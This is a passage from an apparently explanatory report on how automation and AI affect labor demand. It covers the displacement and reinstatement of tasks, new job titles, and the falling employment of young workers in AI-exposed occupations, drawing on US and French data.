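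Wossnig chooses the strength of reinstatement as an input, so we can't use the simulation to predict which case to expect. The central value is 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no new tasks. Wossnig bases it on Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that reinstatement in the United States has been weaker since 1987 than before. Nobody yet has an estimate for an economy with today's AI.

### Fewer jobs or lower wages?

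The 2019 model explains changes in the wage bill but not how those changes split between employment and wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo say the split depends on how willing people are to work at different wages and on labor market imperfections, and they leave both out of the model.

This is a large omission for anyone reading job counts, because the same loss of labor demand can leave the number of jobs unchanged or reduce it seriously. Take the machines that cost half as much as workers and cut the wage bill by about 11 percent. If everyone keeps working whatever the pay, wages fall by 11 percent and the number of jobs doesn't change. If contracts or custom keep wages from falling, 11 percent of the jobs disappear. If people reduce their work by half a percent for every 1 percent cut in wages, employment falls by about 4 percent and wages by about 7 percent.

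Wossnig tried to fill this gap with another parameter, the fraction of displaced labor that becomes unemployed instead of lowering everyone's pay. Varying it from 0.1 to 0.5 changed the simulated unemployment rate by more than 20 percentage points. Wossnig says it has the least evidence behind it of any parameter in the model.

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, distinguishes three forms that a fall in employment can take, which are layoffs, lower wages and hiring freezes, and expects hiring freezes to come first. They are also the hardest to notice, because when a firm never creates a job, there is no layoff to count.

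The 2019 model also has only one kind of worker, so it cannot show whose jobs or wages suffer. In *Tasks At Work* (2025), Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo let firms assign tasks to workers with different skills as well as to capital. Such a model could account for age if beginners and experienced staff do different tasks. If AI takes over the beginners' tasks while the new tasks require experience, an occupation's wage bill could hold steady while its youngest workers lose jobs or wages.

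### Why anyone invents new tasks

The 2019 paper does not explain why N changes. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, had already proposed that it changes because inventors seek profit, which they can earn either by automating old tasks or by creating new ones.

Suppose a developer can build software that does a clerk's job for $45,000 a year, or design a new service in which each employee brings in $52,000 a year. At a wage of $50,000, the software saves $5,000 per clerk and the service earns $2,000 per employee, so the developer builds the software. If automation then pushes the wage down to $46,000, the software saves $1,000 and the service earns $6,000, so the new service becomes the better project.

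Automation thus makes labor cheaper, which discourages further automation and encourages new tasks. This can happen while wages rise, because labor only has to become cheap relative to what it produces. In the 2018 model, this can lead to a stable path on which automation and new tasks advance together and the labor share stops falling. However, the correction starts only after labor has become cheaper, so workers first receive a smaller share of what they produce. In an extension with different skill levels, inequality also rises during the transition, whether faster automation or new tasks drive it.

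In a short summary of the paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo caution that nothing guarantees the incentive will be strong enough. Their 2019 paper lists things that weaken it: US tax law subsidizes equipment and taxes employment, large technology companies have built their businesses around automation, and research into new tasks takes longer to pay off.

The incentive to invent work for people can also fail completely. In the 2018 model, machines end up doing every task if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run. When machines are cheaper, wages must fall further before inventing work for people becomes the better choice. In the developer's case, the service becomes the better project once the wage drops below $48,500 if the software costs $45,000, but only below $28,500 if it costs $5,000.

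### If AI can do the new tasks too

Even a strong incentive to invent new tasks helps workers only if people do those tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo build this in by assuming that people have the advantage at the right end of the line. They mention in a footnote that some new tasks, such as automated detection, suit capital better, and set those aside.

Without that assumption, the developer might still launch the new service but staff it with AI. Suppose N rises from 1 to 1.10 as before. If AI performs half of the new tasks from the start, the labor share recovers only from 50 to 55 percent. If AI performs all of them, the share stays at 50 percent, however many new tasks appear.

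In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) offer a reason why people might keep an advantage for a while. AI needs much more data than people do to learn a task, so people are better at new tasks. But by doing these tasks, people produce the data that AI needs to replace them. AI may be able to do a new task even before people have produced this data, if data from similar, older tasks is good enough.

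Which of these happens depends on how quickly new tasks appear and how well data carries over between tasks. When new tasks appear quickly, the tasks most similar to them are also new, so little data carries over and people have work to do. When they appear slowly, AI has already learned similar tasks and can start on the new one almost immediately. Farboodi and colleagues sketch this as an extension of their main model, which has a fixed set of tasks. In the main model, full automation takes a very long time if the amount of capital is fixed, because people keep doing the tasks they can do at a lower cost than machines.

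A temporary advantage in new tasks can still support a high labor share if it lasts long enough. With σ equal to 1, suppose N rises by 0.02 a year and machines take over each new task after 30 years. People then do the tasks introduced in the last 30 years, and the labor share is 0.02 times 30, or 60 percent. If AI shortens the delay to 10 years while new tasks keep appearing at the same rate, the share eventually falls to 20 percent. Keeping it at 60 percent would require new tasks to appear three times as fast.

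## What did displacement and reinstatement look like before generative AI?

No statistical agency records how fast machines take over tasks or how fast new tasks for people appear. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer both from national accounts, which show how much of each industry's income goes to workers. Other economists have looked for new work directly in census lists of job titles.

### Reading tasks from income

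In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, only prices and the allocation of tasks can change an industry's labor share. They therefore subtract the part of the observed change that prices explain and attribute the rest (the residual) to changes in the allocation of tasks.

Suppose an industry's labor share falls from 60 to 57 percent over five years, a drop of 5 percent, while the effective wage rises 10 percent relative to the effective price of capital. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.8, that price change alone would have raised the labor share by about 0.8 percent. The residual is minus 5.8 percent, which Acemoglu and Restrepo count as displacement. If the share had instead risen to 63 percent, the residual would be plus 4.2 percent, which they would count as reinstatement. They use five-year averages to limit the effect of measurement errors, then add up the industries, weighted by employment.

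To calculate effective prices, they also have to assume a growth rate for labor's productivity relative to capital's. They use the growth rate of output per worker, which was 2 percent a year up to 1987 and 1.46 percent afterward. They consider these rates upper bounds, which would make their estimates of displacement too low, and report that other reasonable rates change the results little.

The calculation uses industries' income and factor prices, not the number of people in each occupation. If an insurer stops hiring beginners and spends the money on raises for experienced staff, its labor share stays the same and the calculation shows no displacement. The same is true if an industry loses a tenth of its jobs because customers leave, as long as total pay and value added fall by the same proportion.

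### Farms and factories

Nineteenth-century American farming shows how displacement and reinstatement can happen in different places. As horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced manual labor, the labor share in agriculture fell from 33 percent to 17 percent between about 1850 and 1870. Agriculture then made up about a third of the economy, so a loss this large could have reduced overall demand for labor.

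Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that demand for labor rose instead, for two reasons. Production shifted from farms to industry, where workers received a much larger share of income. The labor share within industry also rose, from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890, which they interpret as a sign of new tasks. Historians' accounts of new jobs in farm-equipment factories, cotton mills and, later, offices support this interpretation.

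### Two periods since 1947

The accounts for the years after the Second World War are detailed enough to apply the full method. They cover 43 private-sector industries up to 1987 and 61 after. The table shows average yearly contributions to the growth of the wage bill per person. Shifts between industries and changes in factor prices account for the small remainder.

| Percent a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
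|---|---|---|
| Growth of the wage bill per person | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Displacement and reinstatement combined | −0.01 | −0.35 |

The first period had plenty of automation, but new tasks made up for almost all of the displacement. In the second, displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed down. Together, these changes reduced labor demand by about 10 percent over the 30 years. In manufacturing, displacement alone reduced labor demand by about 1.1 percent a year, or roughly 30 percent in total. Shifts between industries did not raise labor demand as they had in the nineteenth century, because the growing service industries had about the same labor share as manufacturing.

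Slower productivity growth still explains most of the slowdown in wage-bill growth. It accounts for almost 0.9 of the roughly 1.2 percentage points by which growth fell between the two periods, and the worse balance between displacement and reinstatement accounts for about 0.3. Acemoglu and Restrepo think the two causes are connected, because new tasks raise productivity and so-so automation raises it only a little, but their decomposition does not test this.

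### What else could move the residual

Displacement and reinstatement are estimated from a residual, which also contains everything else the calculation leaves out. The method also treats each industry as if it either automated or created new tasks in any five-year window, but not both. If automation lowers an industry's labor share by 3 percent while new tasks raise it by 2 percent, the method records 1 percent of displacement and no reinstatement. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their figures for both effects are lower bounds in such cases. The net figure would still be right, so in this respect the net loss of 0.35 percent a year is more reliable than the separate estimates of 0.70 percent for displacement and 0.35 percent for reinstatement.

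Market power is a bigger problem because it can distort the combined figure too. Suppose a firm has value added of 100 and pays its workers 60. If weaker competition lets it raise prices enough to lift value added to 110, with the same staff doing the same work for the same pay, its labor share falls from 60 to 54.5 percent. The method would record displacement even though no tasks had moved from workers to machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their estimates could be confounded by changes in markups (the gap between prices and costs) or in monopsony (employers' power to hold down pay because workers have few alternatives). Ordinary wage bargaining is less of a problem, provided that firms still choose how many people to employ at the resulting wage.

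Mismeasured capital can have the same effect as a markup. If the firm spends 10 on software and statisticians count this as a running cost, value added is 100. If they count it as an investment, value added is 110 and the labor share is again 54.5 percent. An economy that spends more and more on software can therefore show a falling labor share partly because of how statisticians classify the spending.

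Any such force that acted on all industries at once would also reproduce the historical pattern. Suppose half the industries in an economy have a residual of plus 1 percent a year and half have minus 1 percent. Displacement and reinstatement are then both 0.5 percent. If rising markups lower every industry's residual by 0.4 points, displacement rises to 0.7 percent and reinstatement falls to 0.3 percent, even though neither automation nor the creation of tasks has changed. Those figures are close to what Acemoglu and Restrepo found after 1987.

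They offer some evidence that the residual reflects tasks. Between 1987 and 2017, it was more negative in industries that adopted more robots or started with more routine jobs. Among 148 detailed manufacturing industries, it was also more negative where more firms used automation technologies such as computer-controlled machinery. It was more positive in industries with more new job titles or a growing range of occupations. Imports of finished goods from China made no difference to it. Offshoring, or moving some tasks abroad, lowered the residual, but mostly in different industries from automation. They also calculated that explaining the labor shares without any shift in tasks would require changes in labor's or capital's general productivity several times larger than the country's actual productivity growth.

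These checks are good evidence that the residual is related to automation, but weaker evidence for its size, because they compare industries with each other. If markups rose by the same amount in every industry, the industries with more robots would still have more negative residuals, and the correlation would be just as strong. The evidence therefore supports a real shift against labor after 1987 better than it supports the exact figures.

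### Which workers lost tasks

Industry averages cannot show who bears the loss. In Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, the same two economists estimate it for groups of workers defined by traits such as education, sex and age. The supplement to the published version, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), defines a group's task displacement as the sum, over all industries, of

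share of the group's pay earned in the industry × the group's relative specialization in routine jobs there × percent fall in the industry's labor share

Routine jobs, such as bookkeeping or assembly, mostly follow set procedures. Suppose a group earns half its pay in insurance, where automation has cut the labor share by 10 percent, and half in nursing care, where nothing has changed. If its members are 1.5 times as concentrated in routine jobs as insurance workers in general, the group's task displacement is 0.5 × 1.5 × 10, or 7.5 percent. A group with the same pay split but half the average concentration in routine jobs would have a task displacement of 2.5 percent.

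Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute between 50 and 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to the relative wage declines of groups of workers who specialized in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. They also find that automation can change wages this much while raising productivity only modestly, as the argument about so-so technologies suggests.

This study partly answers the objection about market power. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that their measure captures automation, and to a lesser degree offshoring, rather than markups, market power or the decline of unions. But their evidence is about differences between groups of workers, so it doesn't settle how much of the fall in the overall labor share came from automation. A force that hurt all groups equally would not show up in wage inequality.

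The measure also assumes that automation takes over routine jobs. That was sensible for robots and earlier software, but language models can draft contracts and write code, so applying the measure to AI would require a different assumption about which workers are at risk.

### Counting new job titles

The residual method infers new tasks from a rising labor share. Jeffrey Lin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, looked for them directly in *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (2009; journal version 2011). He compared successive official lists of job titles and used the agencies' notes to exclude titles the agencies had only renamed. In the 2000 census, 29 of the 30 titles under the occupation "network systems and data communication analysts" were new since 1990, including web designer.

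The census data available to Lin gave employment only for broader occupations, so he assumed that workers were spread evenly across the job titles within each one. On this basis, he estimated that 8.5 percent of workers in 1980 did work that officials had not listed in 1965. The figure was 8.2 percent in 1990 for work new since 1977, and 4.4 percent in 2000 for work new since 1990. Lin warns against comparing the years directly because the lists came from different sources, so the drop in 2000 may not reflect the slowdown in reinstatement.

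*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 1940–2018 using a single source, the index Census Bureau staff use to classify the job descriptions people write on their forms. When staff repeatedly find a description that fits no existing title, managers decide whether to add one. They added "airplane designer" in 1950, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. There were sommeliers before 2010, but too few to get their own entry, so a new title can reflect growth in an existing specialty as well as the creation of a new one.

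Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 percent of US employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production jobs. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical occupations. Since then, most of it has been in well-paid professions and a smaller part in low-paid services.

The 60 percent figure depends on the same assumption about evenly spread workers, and later evidence suggests that it is too high. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, uses the job titles that individual workers wrote on their survey forms. In 2011–2023, 18.3 percent of workers held jobs with titles introduced since 1970, while the older method would have put the figure at about one in three. Some of the difference arises because new specialties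 take time to gain workers, so the error may be smaller for titles that go back to the 1940s. The direct count may also be a little low, because the team required a closer match before classifying a job as new.

New job titles establish that new work for people has been common for 80 years, which the residual alone could not. But even a perfect count of them would not show whether reinstatement had kept up with displacement, because the Census Bureau rarely deletes old titles and so its index records new work but not lost work. Many people in new jobs would also have otherwise worked in older occupations. Displacement can be fast. After AT&T introduced mechanical switching in a city between 1920 and 1940, the number of telephone operators there fell by 50 to 80 percent within a decade.

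### Patents that replace work and patents that add to it

Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of occupations to find out where new work comes from. They count a patent as automation if its text resembles descriptions of the tasks workers perform, and as augmentation if it resembles descriptions of what the occupation produces, as given by its job titles. A patent for an automatic mail-processing machine counts as automation for mail handlers, while one for strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation for beauty workers. Many patents are both, and occupations with more of one kind usually have more of the other.

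An occupation with 10 percent more augmentation patents gained new titles about 1.8 percent faster over a decade. Automation patents made no clear difference to new titles once the comparison controlled for augmentation. Having 10 percent more augmentation patents raised an occupation's employment growth by about 0.15 percentage points per decade, while having 10 percent more automation patents lowered it by about 0.23 points. Wage bills moved in the same directions.

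Patents and jobs may both respond to something else, such as rising demand for an occupation's services. To address this, Autor and colleagues made a second estimate using only the variation in patents that followed from technical breakthroughs two decades earlier, whose timing employers could hardly have foreseen. The estimated effects on employment grew to about 0.4 points in each direction. This is better evidence of causation than the industry residuals, but it compares occupations with each other, so it cannot show the total effect on employment across the economy.

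The patent data also suggest a change around 1980. The link between augmentation patents and new titles was about half as strong afterward as before. Automation's negative effect on labor demand grew, while augmentation's positive effect did not. Autor and colleagues caution that their patent measures are too imprecise for firm conclusions. Still, Acemoglu and Restrepo used different data and found a shift in the same direction at about the same time, so markups or accounting rules are less likely to explain the whole residual.

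Technology is only one source of new job titles. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the creation of new titles in the occupations it affected, while demand from an aging population sped it up in others, such as nursing. Weak sales, as well as automation, can therefore cause a shortage of new work.

The 2026 study by Autor and colleagues, which compares people within the same detailed occupation, industry and county, found that workers under 30 were the most likely to hold a new job title, both in 1950 and in 2011–2023. More educated workers were also more likely to hold one. New work paid about 1.8 percent more than older work done by similar people, and about 3.8 percent more if it was linked to new technology. This premium was largest for titles added after 2000 and had vanished for those from the 1970s, perhaps because the skills had become common. The newest titles date from 2018,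 so the data don't include any work that generative AI has created.

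## What has happened to young workers in AI-exposed occupations?

ADP runs the payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million people in the United States, so its records show almost in real time who has a job and what it pays. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use a sample of these records to follow employment by age and occupation. They first released the study in August 2025. The August 2026 revision includes data through June 2026 and the calculation behind the 19 percent gap.

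The sample includes only firms that appear in every month from January 2021 on. Otherwise, each new ADP client would look like a burst of hiring. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees under 70 each month. It leans toward larger firms and toward manufacturing and wholesale trade, and has few firms with fewer than ten employees. Firms that survive for more than five years also tend to do better than others, and employment in the sample has grown faster than in the country as a whole. The growth rates for each group may therefore be too high, though this affects comparisons between groups less. Results are similar without the restriction to firms present in every month.

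ADP assigns each job title to a standard occupation. About 30 percent of the records have no job title, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the same worker's title from another month where they can. They sort occupations into five groups by β score, the 2023 rating of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could speed up. Software developers are in the most exposed group, and the least exposed group includes manual labor, cleaning and some healthcare jobs.

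### Calculating the gap

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. About 57 percent of the young workers were in the two most exposed groups at the start. The table scales these figures to 1,000 young workers.

| | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
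| Two most exposed groups | 570 | 507 | −11% |
| Three less exposed groups | 430 | 473 | +10% |
| All young workers | 1,000 | 980 | −2% |

If the exposed occupations had also grown by 10 percent, they would now have 627 young workers instead of 507. The shortfall is 19 percent, because the ratio of the two growth factors, 0.89/1.10, is about 0.81. About half of the 120 missing jobs existed in 2022 and the other half would have been added since, so the shortfall does not mean that one in five young workers lost a job.

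The gap depends as much on the less exposed occupations as on the exposed ones, and employment in one group can affect employment in the other. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a warehouse. If 20 of the 473 people in less exposed jobs are there for such a reason, then without them those occupations would have grown by about 5 percent, and the gap would be about 16 percent. Nobody knows how many people have moved in this way, but any who did make the gap larger than the actual shortfall in exposed jobs.

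The 2025 versions of the study gave lower figures of 13 percent, with data through July 2025, and 16 percent, with data through September. These came from a regression that compared exposure groups within the same firm. If a software company cut its young staff by a fifth in every occupation, the regression would exclude the cut as a firm-wide change. The simple comparison includes such cuts, which widen the gap because software companies employ mostly people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer the simple comparison because it requires no modeling choices. The within-firm estimates were also more sensitive to improvements in the data processing.

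Under the new method, the gap grew by 4 points, from 15 percent with data through July 2025 to 19 percent 11 months later. Comparing the old method's 13 percent with the new method's 19 percent would overstate the increase as 6 points.

### Older workers and exposed occupations as a whole

The pattern looks very different for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth in the most and least exposed groups within each age band, this time using firms present since January 2018.

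| Age | Growth in the most exposed group minus growth in the least exposed (percentage points) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −18 | ±7 |
| 26–30 | −5 | ±6 |
| 31–34 | −1 | ±6 |
| 35–40 | 0 | ±6 |
| 41–49 | +3 | ±6 |
| 50 and over | −1 | ±6 |

The difference extends past age 25. In the panel that starts in 2021, the figure for ages 26 to 30 is −7 points, which is too large to attribute to chance, and workers in their early thirties show a smaller decline in the second most exposed group. Neither panel shows a clear decline for workers aged 35 and older. Employment of 35-to-49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

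Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses barely affect the totals. Total employment rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy. The argument from job counts to a loss of influence starts with the claim that employment has fallen in exposed occupations. In these data, that claim is true for the youngest workers but false for the occupations as a whole.

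The decline among young workers varies by occupation, sex and region. About 30 percent of the most exposed occupations employed more young workers in June 2026 than in November 2022, compared with about 60 percent of the least exposed. Employment fell more steeply for young women than for young men, probably because more young women work in exposed occupations that are shrinking. Within the most exposed group, employment of young workers fell by about 21 percent in the West, 13 percent in the Northeast, 9 percent in the Midwest and 7 percent in the South. The decline is also steeper in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks.

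Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these findings as descriptive, not as an estimate of AI's effect, because part of the divergence predates ChatGPT, controlling for education shrinks it, and national surveys show a weaker pattern.

### Fewer hires, not more departures

Almost everyone aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 was 18 to 22 in November 2022, so the two counts cover mostly different people. The number of young workers can therefore fall without any dismissals if employers hire fewer people from the next cohort.

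Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks aged 22 to 25. Each year, 40 percent of them leave or turn 26, and the firm hires 40 new ones. Then it cuts hiring to 36 a year and keeps it there. After one year it has 96 young clerks, after two years about 94, and eventually 90. The hiring rate (hires divided by employment) drops from 40 to 36 percent at first, then returns to 40 percent as the group shrinks to 90. A researcher who looked only at the rate would think hiring had recovered, although the firm still hires four fewer young clerks a year than before.

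In the ADP records, both hiring and separation rates have fallen since 2022 at all ages and levels of exposure. Economists call this a "low hire, low fire" labor market, and it is hardest on people looking for a first job. Among young workers, separation rates fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. The difference between the two groups is in hiring rates, which diverged after 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found little change in how many young workers were aging out of the group or switching to less exposed occupations.

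This makes a wave of dismissals unlikely as the main explanation, but some workers may still have lost jobs to AI. Separations include both layoffs and resignations, so layoffs could rise while total separations fall if enough people stay in jobs they would otherwise have quit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

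### The same pattern in government records

A payroll company's data cover only its clients, so it matters whether official data show the same pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses administrative records that link employees to their employers. The tabulations show age, industry and state but not occupation, so Tucker ranked combinations of industry and state, such as insurance in Ohio, by their AI exposure and followed workers aged 22 to 24 in each.

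In the most exposed fifth of these combinations, employment of young workers fell by 12 percent, after regression adjustments, over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. It was stable in less exposed industries. The 12 percent decline is close to the 15 percent gap in the ADP data for July 2025, although the age range, the method and the unit of comparison all differ. An industry measure also gives an insurer's claims clerks and janitors the same score, which would tend to hide part of any difference between exposed and unexposed jobs.

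Tucker likewise found that employment fell mainly because of a drop in hires. The number of hires fell immediately and sharply, and stayed low. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because there were fewer young workers to divide by, as at the insurer with 90 clerks. Higher exposure went together with fewer young hires and lower young employment in most sectors, so one troubled sector did not produce the whole result, even though a few sectors dominate the most exposed fifth.

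Tucker then examined the timing. One of his methods, a triple-difference estimate, compares young with older workers, more with less exposed industries, and the periods before and after ChatGPT's release. It gives some evidence that employment, hiring and separations began to shift earlier, around the start of the pandemic. Tucker discusses remote work and rising education levels in exposed occupations as possible reasons. But when ChatGPT appeared, two measures dropped abruptly relative to those for older workers in the same industries: the jobs that growing employers added for young people and the hires that replaced young people who had left.

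A drop this abrupt is hard to interpret because few firms could have reorganized their work around a chatbot within weeks of its release. Employers may have held back on hiring because they expected AI to improve, or something else may have affected the same industries at about the same time.

One possible cause is the rise in interest rates, which the US Federal Reserve began in March 2022. Tucker estimated how industries had responded to unexpected changes in monetary policy and found that highly exposed industries were, on average, not especially sensitive to them. He calculated that the monetary policy shocks up to 2023 could account for at most a quarter of the relative decline in young employment through mid-2025, or about 3 of the 12 percentage points. He found no evidence that these shocks could explain the rapid fall in hires.

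### Permanent contracts in France

French data allow a comparison under different employment laws. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) examined permanent contracts in *Generative AI*, a study published by the Banque de France, the country's central bank. According to *IA générative*, a Le Monde Informatique news report on the study, they combined administrative records of hires and contract endings from January 2019 to March 2026 with a central bank survey of firms' use of AI. To measure exposure, they had a language model judge how well AI could do each occupation's tasks, allowing for the expertise, physical presence and human contact the work requires. Translators, journalists and word-processing operators ranked among the most exposed.

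The study covers more than 1,500 occupations. *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (Journal du Net, 2026) reports that permanent hires of 21-to-29-year-olds have fallen by 28.3 percent since November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed. The 20.8-point gap narrows with workers' age, as in the United States. Le Monde Informatique puts the drop in the most exposed occupations at about 75,000 hires a year.

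Although these figures are very similar to the American ones, they measure how many young people start jobs, while the 19 percent gap in the ADP data is about how many have jobs. A large difference in hiring can go with a small difference in employment if departures fall too. In France, contract endings among the young fell by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed. Suppose that in each category 1,000 young people a year used to start permanent jobs and 1,000 used to leave them. In the most exposed occupations, 717 would now start and 770 leave, a net loss of 53 a year. In the least exposed, 925 would start and 940 leave, a net loss of 15.

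It is also unclear whether resignations or hiring fell first. If fewer people resign, firms have fewer vacancies to fill and hire less, even if they want as many employees as before. But people may also stay in their jobs because they see that few firms are hiring. Either way, it is harder to get a job in an exposed occupation, though people who already have one are fairly secure.

Bergeaud and colleagues found that total employment at firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. This is evidence against large overall job losses at the firms that use AI most. It is weaker evidence about young workers, whose share of jobs could fall even if a firm's headcount stayed the same.

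### Little change in base pay

When employers want fewer workers, wages can fall, employment can fall, or both. In the ADP data, the adjustment so far has been almost entirely in employment. Inflation-adjusted base salaries have followed similar paths in more and less exposed occupations, for both young and older workers.

Average pay can mislead because if the insurer stops hiring beginners at $45,000, the average for its remaining young clerks goes up even though nobody got a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new hires. Among those who stayed, base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages, but the differences were small compared with the gap in employment. Among young new hires, starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure. Among older new hires, starting pay rose slightly faster in exposed jobs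 than in other jobs.

Base salary leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions, shares and tips. These matter most in well-paid exposed occupations, so employers there could have cut total pay without the salary data showing it. Tucker measured earnings instead and found that young workers' earnings growth slowed slightly in the most exposed industries compared with less exposed ones. The effect on pay may therefore be small but not zero.

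One explanation is that employers are slow to change wages, so pay could still adjust further. Another is that AI's effects on pay cancel out. Automating a job's simple tasks leaves work that requires more expertise and may pay better, while automating its expert tasks makes the job easier to fill and may lower its pay. The ADP records can't distinguish between these explanations.

If base pay has changed at the same rate across occupations, the total base pay of young workers in exposed jobs is also about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace. That would be a substantial loss of labor demand for this group. It would not mean that employers spend less on these occupations overall, because most of the pay goes to older workers, whose employment has held up.

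### Missing jobs and lost jobs

Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), a summary of a February Axios news story, covers office workers of all ages. It notes that finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services have lost jobs since late 2022 while their output has kept growing. It lists three reasons: companies are correcting their overhiring during the pandemic, streamlining their operations, and automating more work, partly with AI.

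The Burning Glass Institute also notes that these sectors grew steadily in the 2010s, so employment in them is now below its earlier trend as well as below its level of late 2022. A shortfall against trend is different from a fall in employment, and neither necessarily means that people lost their jobs. For example, if a department with 100 employees has been growing by two a year, its trend predicts 106 employees three years later. If nine people retire in that time and the firm hires only six, the department will have 97 employees, which is nine below trend and three fewer than it started with, even though the firm laid off nobody.

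The shortfall depends on a forecast of how employment would have grown. For a sector with 40 million jobs, assuming a trend of 1 percent a year instead of 0.8 percent adds about half a million jobs to the shortfall after six years. Employment growth might also have slowed from its pre-pandemic rate without AI, for example because fewer people were reaching working age. Measuring a fall in employment requires no forecast, but the size of the fall depends on the starting date. If firms had overhired by late 2022, some of the fall since then is a return to normal.

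The Stanford gap also compares employment with a hypothetical level, but it bases that level on other occupations over the same months instead of on the past. A recession that hit all occupations equally would increase the shortfall against trend but leave the Stanford gap unchanged. But people who move from office work into other jobs widen the Stanford gap twice, by lowering employment in office jobs and raising it in the comparison jobs, while they add to a shortfall in office jobs only once.

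The fall in national white-collar employment and the ADP data can both be accurate, although the ADP data show that employment in even the most exposed occupations has grown by 4 percent since November 2022. The ADP panel includes only firms that survived the whole period, and white-collar occupations are not the same group as the occupations most exposed to AI.

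## Is AI the cause of the decline?

Employers' explanations for hiring fewer beginners in exposed jobs are unreliable. Executives face constant questions about how they use AI, so they have a reason to attribute decisions to it that they made on other grounds. As Brookings points out, a chief executive would rather blame AI for a hiring freeze than admit to hiring too many people after the pandemic. Economists therefore look for other ways exposed occupations differ from the rest, and check how much of the gap each difference could explain.

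Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this with the ADP payroll records. They calculated the difference in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, then recalculated it by comparing occupations that are alike in other traits. The table shows the difference in percentage points, with 95 percent margins of error.

| Trait held constant | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
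|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (±7) | −19.3 (±6) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (±8) | −17.4 (±7) |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 (±8) | −17.1 (±7) |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | −15.2 (±9) | −18.5 (±9) |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 (±10) | −5.9 (±15) |
| Interest rates, remote-work ads and degrees together | −8.0 (±11) | −5.1 (±15) |

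### Education

Education is the only control that changes the result much. In the longer panel, holding the share of college graduates constant roughly halves the estimate, from −17.9 to −9.1 points, and adding the controls for interest rates and remote work brings it to −8.0. That last estimate is not statistically significant. Its margin of error runs from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 3, which includes both no effect of exposure and the full original gap.

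The estimate is this imprecise partly because exposed jobs and graduate jobs overlap heavily. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so an accountant's job has no real counterpart there. The calculation therefore has to assume that education makes the same difference to employment whether or not a job is exposed to AI.

Which estimate is better depends on why education matters. Education is a confounder if something other than AI has hurt graduates. For example, the pandemic disrupted schools and universities, and employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. Hiring for graduate jobs would then have fallen whether or not AI could do them, and the smaller estimate would be closer to AI's effect.

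But education may also be the channel through which AI affects employment. Language models are good at codified knowledge, the kind people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and this is most of what a new graduate brings to a job. If AI replaces beginners for that reason, holding education constant removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. Similarly, a study of whether rain causes car accidents would find little effect if it compared only days when the roads were equally wet.

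Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without education as the two ends of a range. They also separate graduate from non-graduate jobs. In occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have a degree, employment declined overall and exposure made little difference. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent do, the most exposed jobs shrank while the least exposed grew, and this difference appeared among workers up to age 30. A problem that affects only graduates cannot explain the pattern in non-graduate jobs. But the pattern in graduate jobs fits the AI explanation less well, because it suggests that even the less exposed ones have become harder to get.

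### Trends that began before ChatGPT

Young workers' employment in exposed and less exposed jobs diverged before ChatGPT was released. If the release had set off the decline, the two should have moved roughly in parallel until then. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose 13 points relative to the least exposed, because desk jobs were safer during the pandemic. This relative employment has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic gain, so that by November 2022 exposed jobs were back to roughly their old relative position, and the other 17 took them below it.

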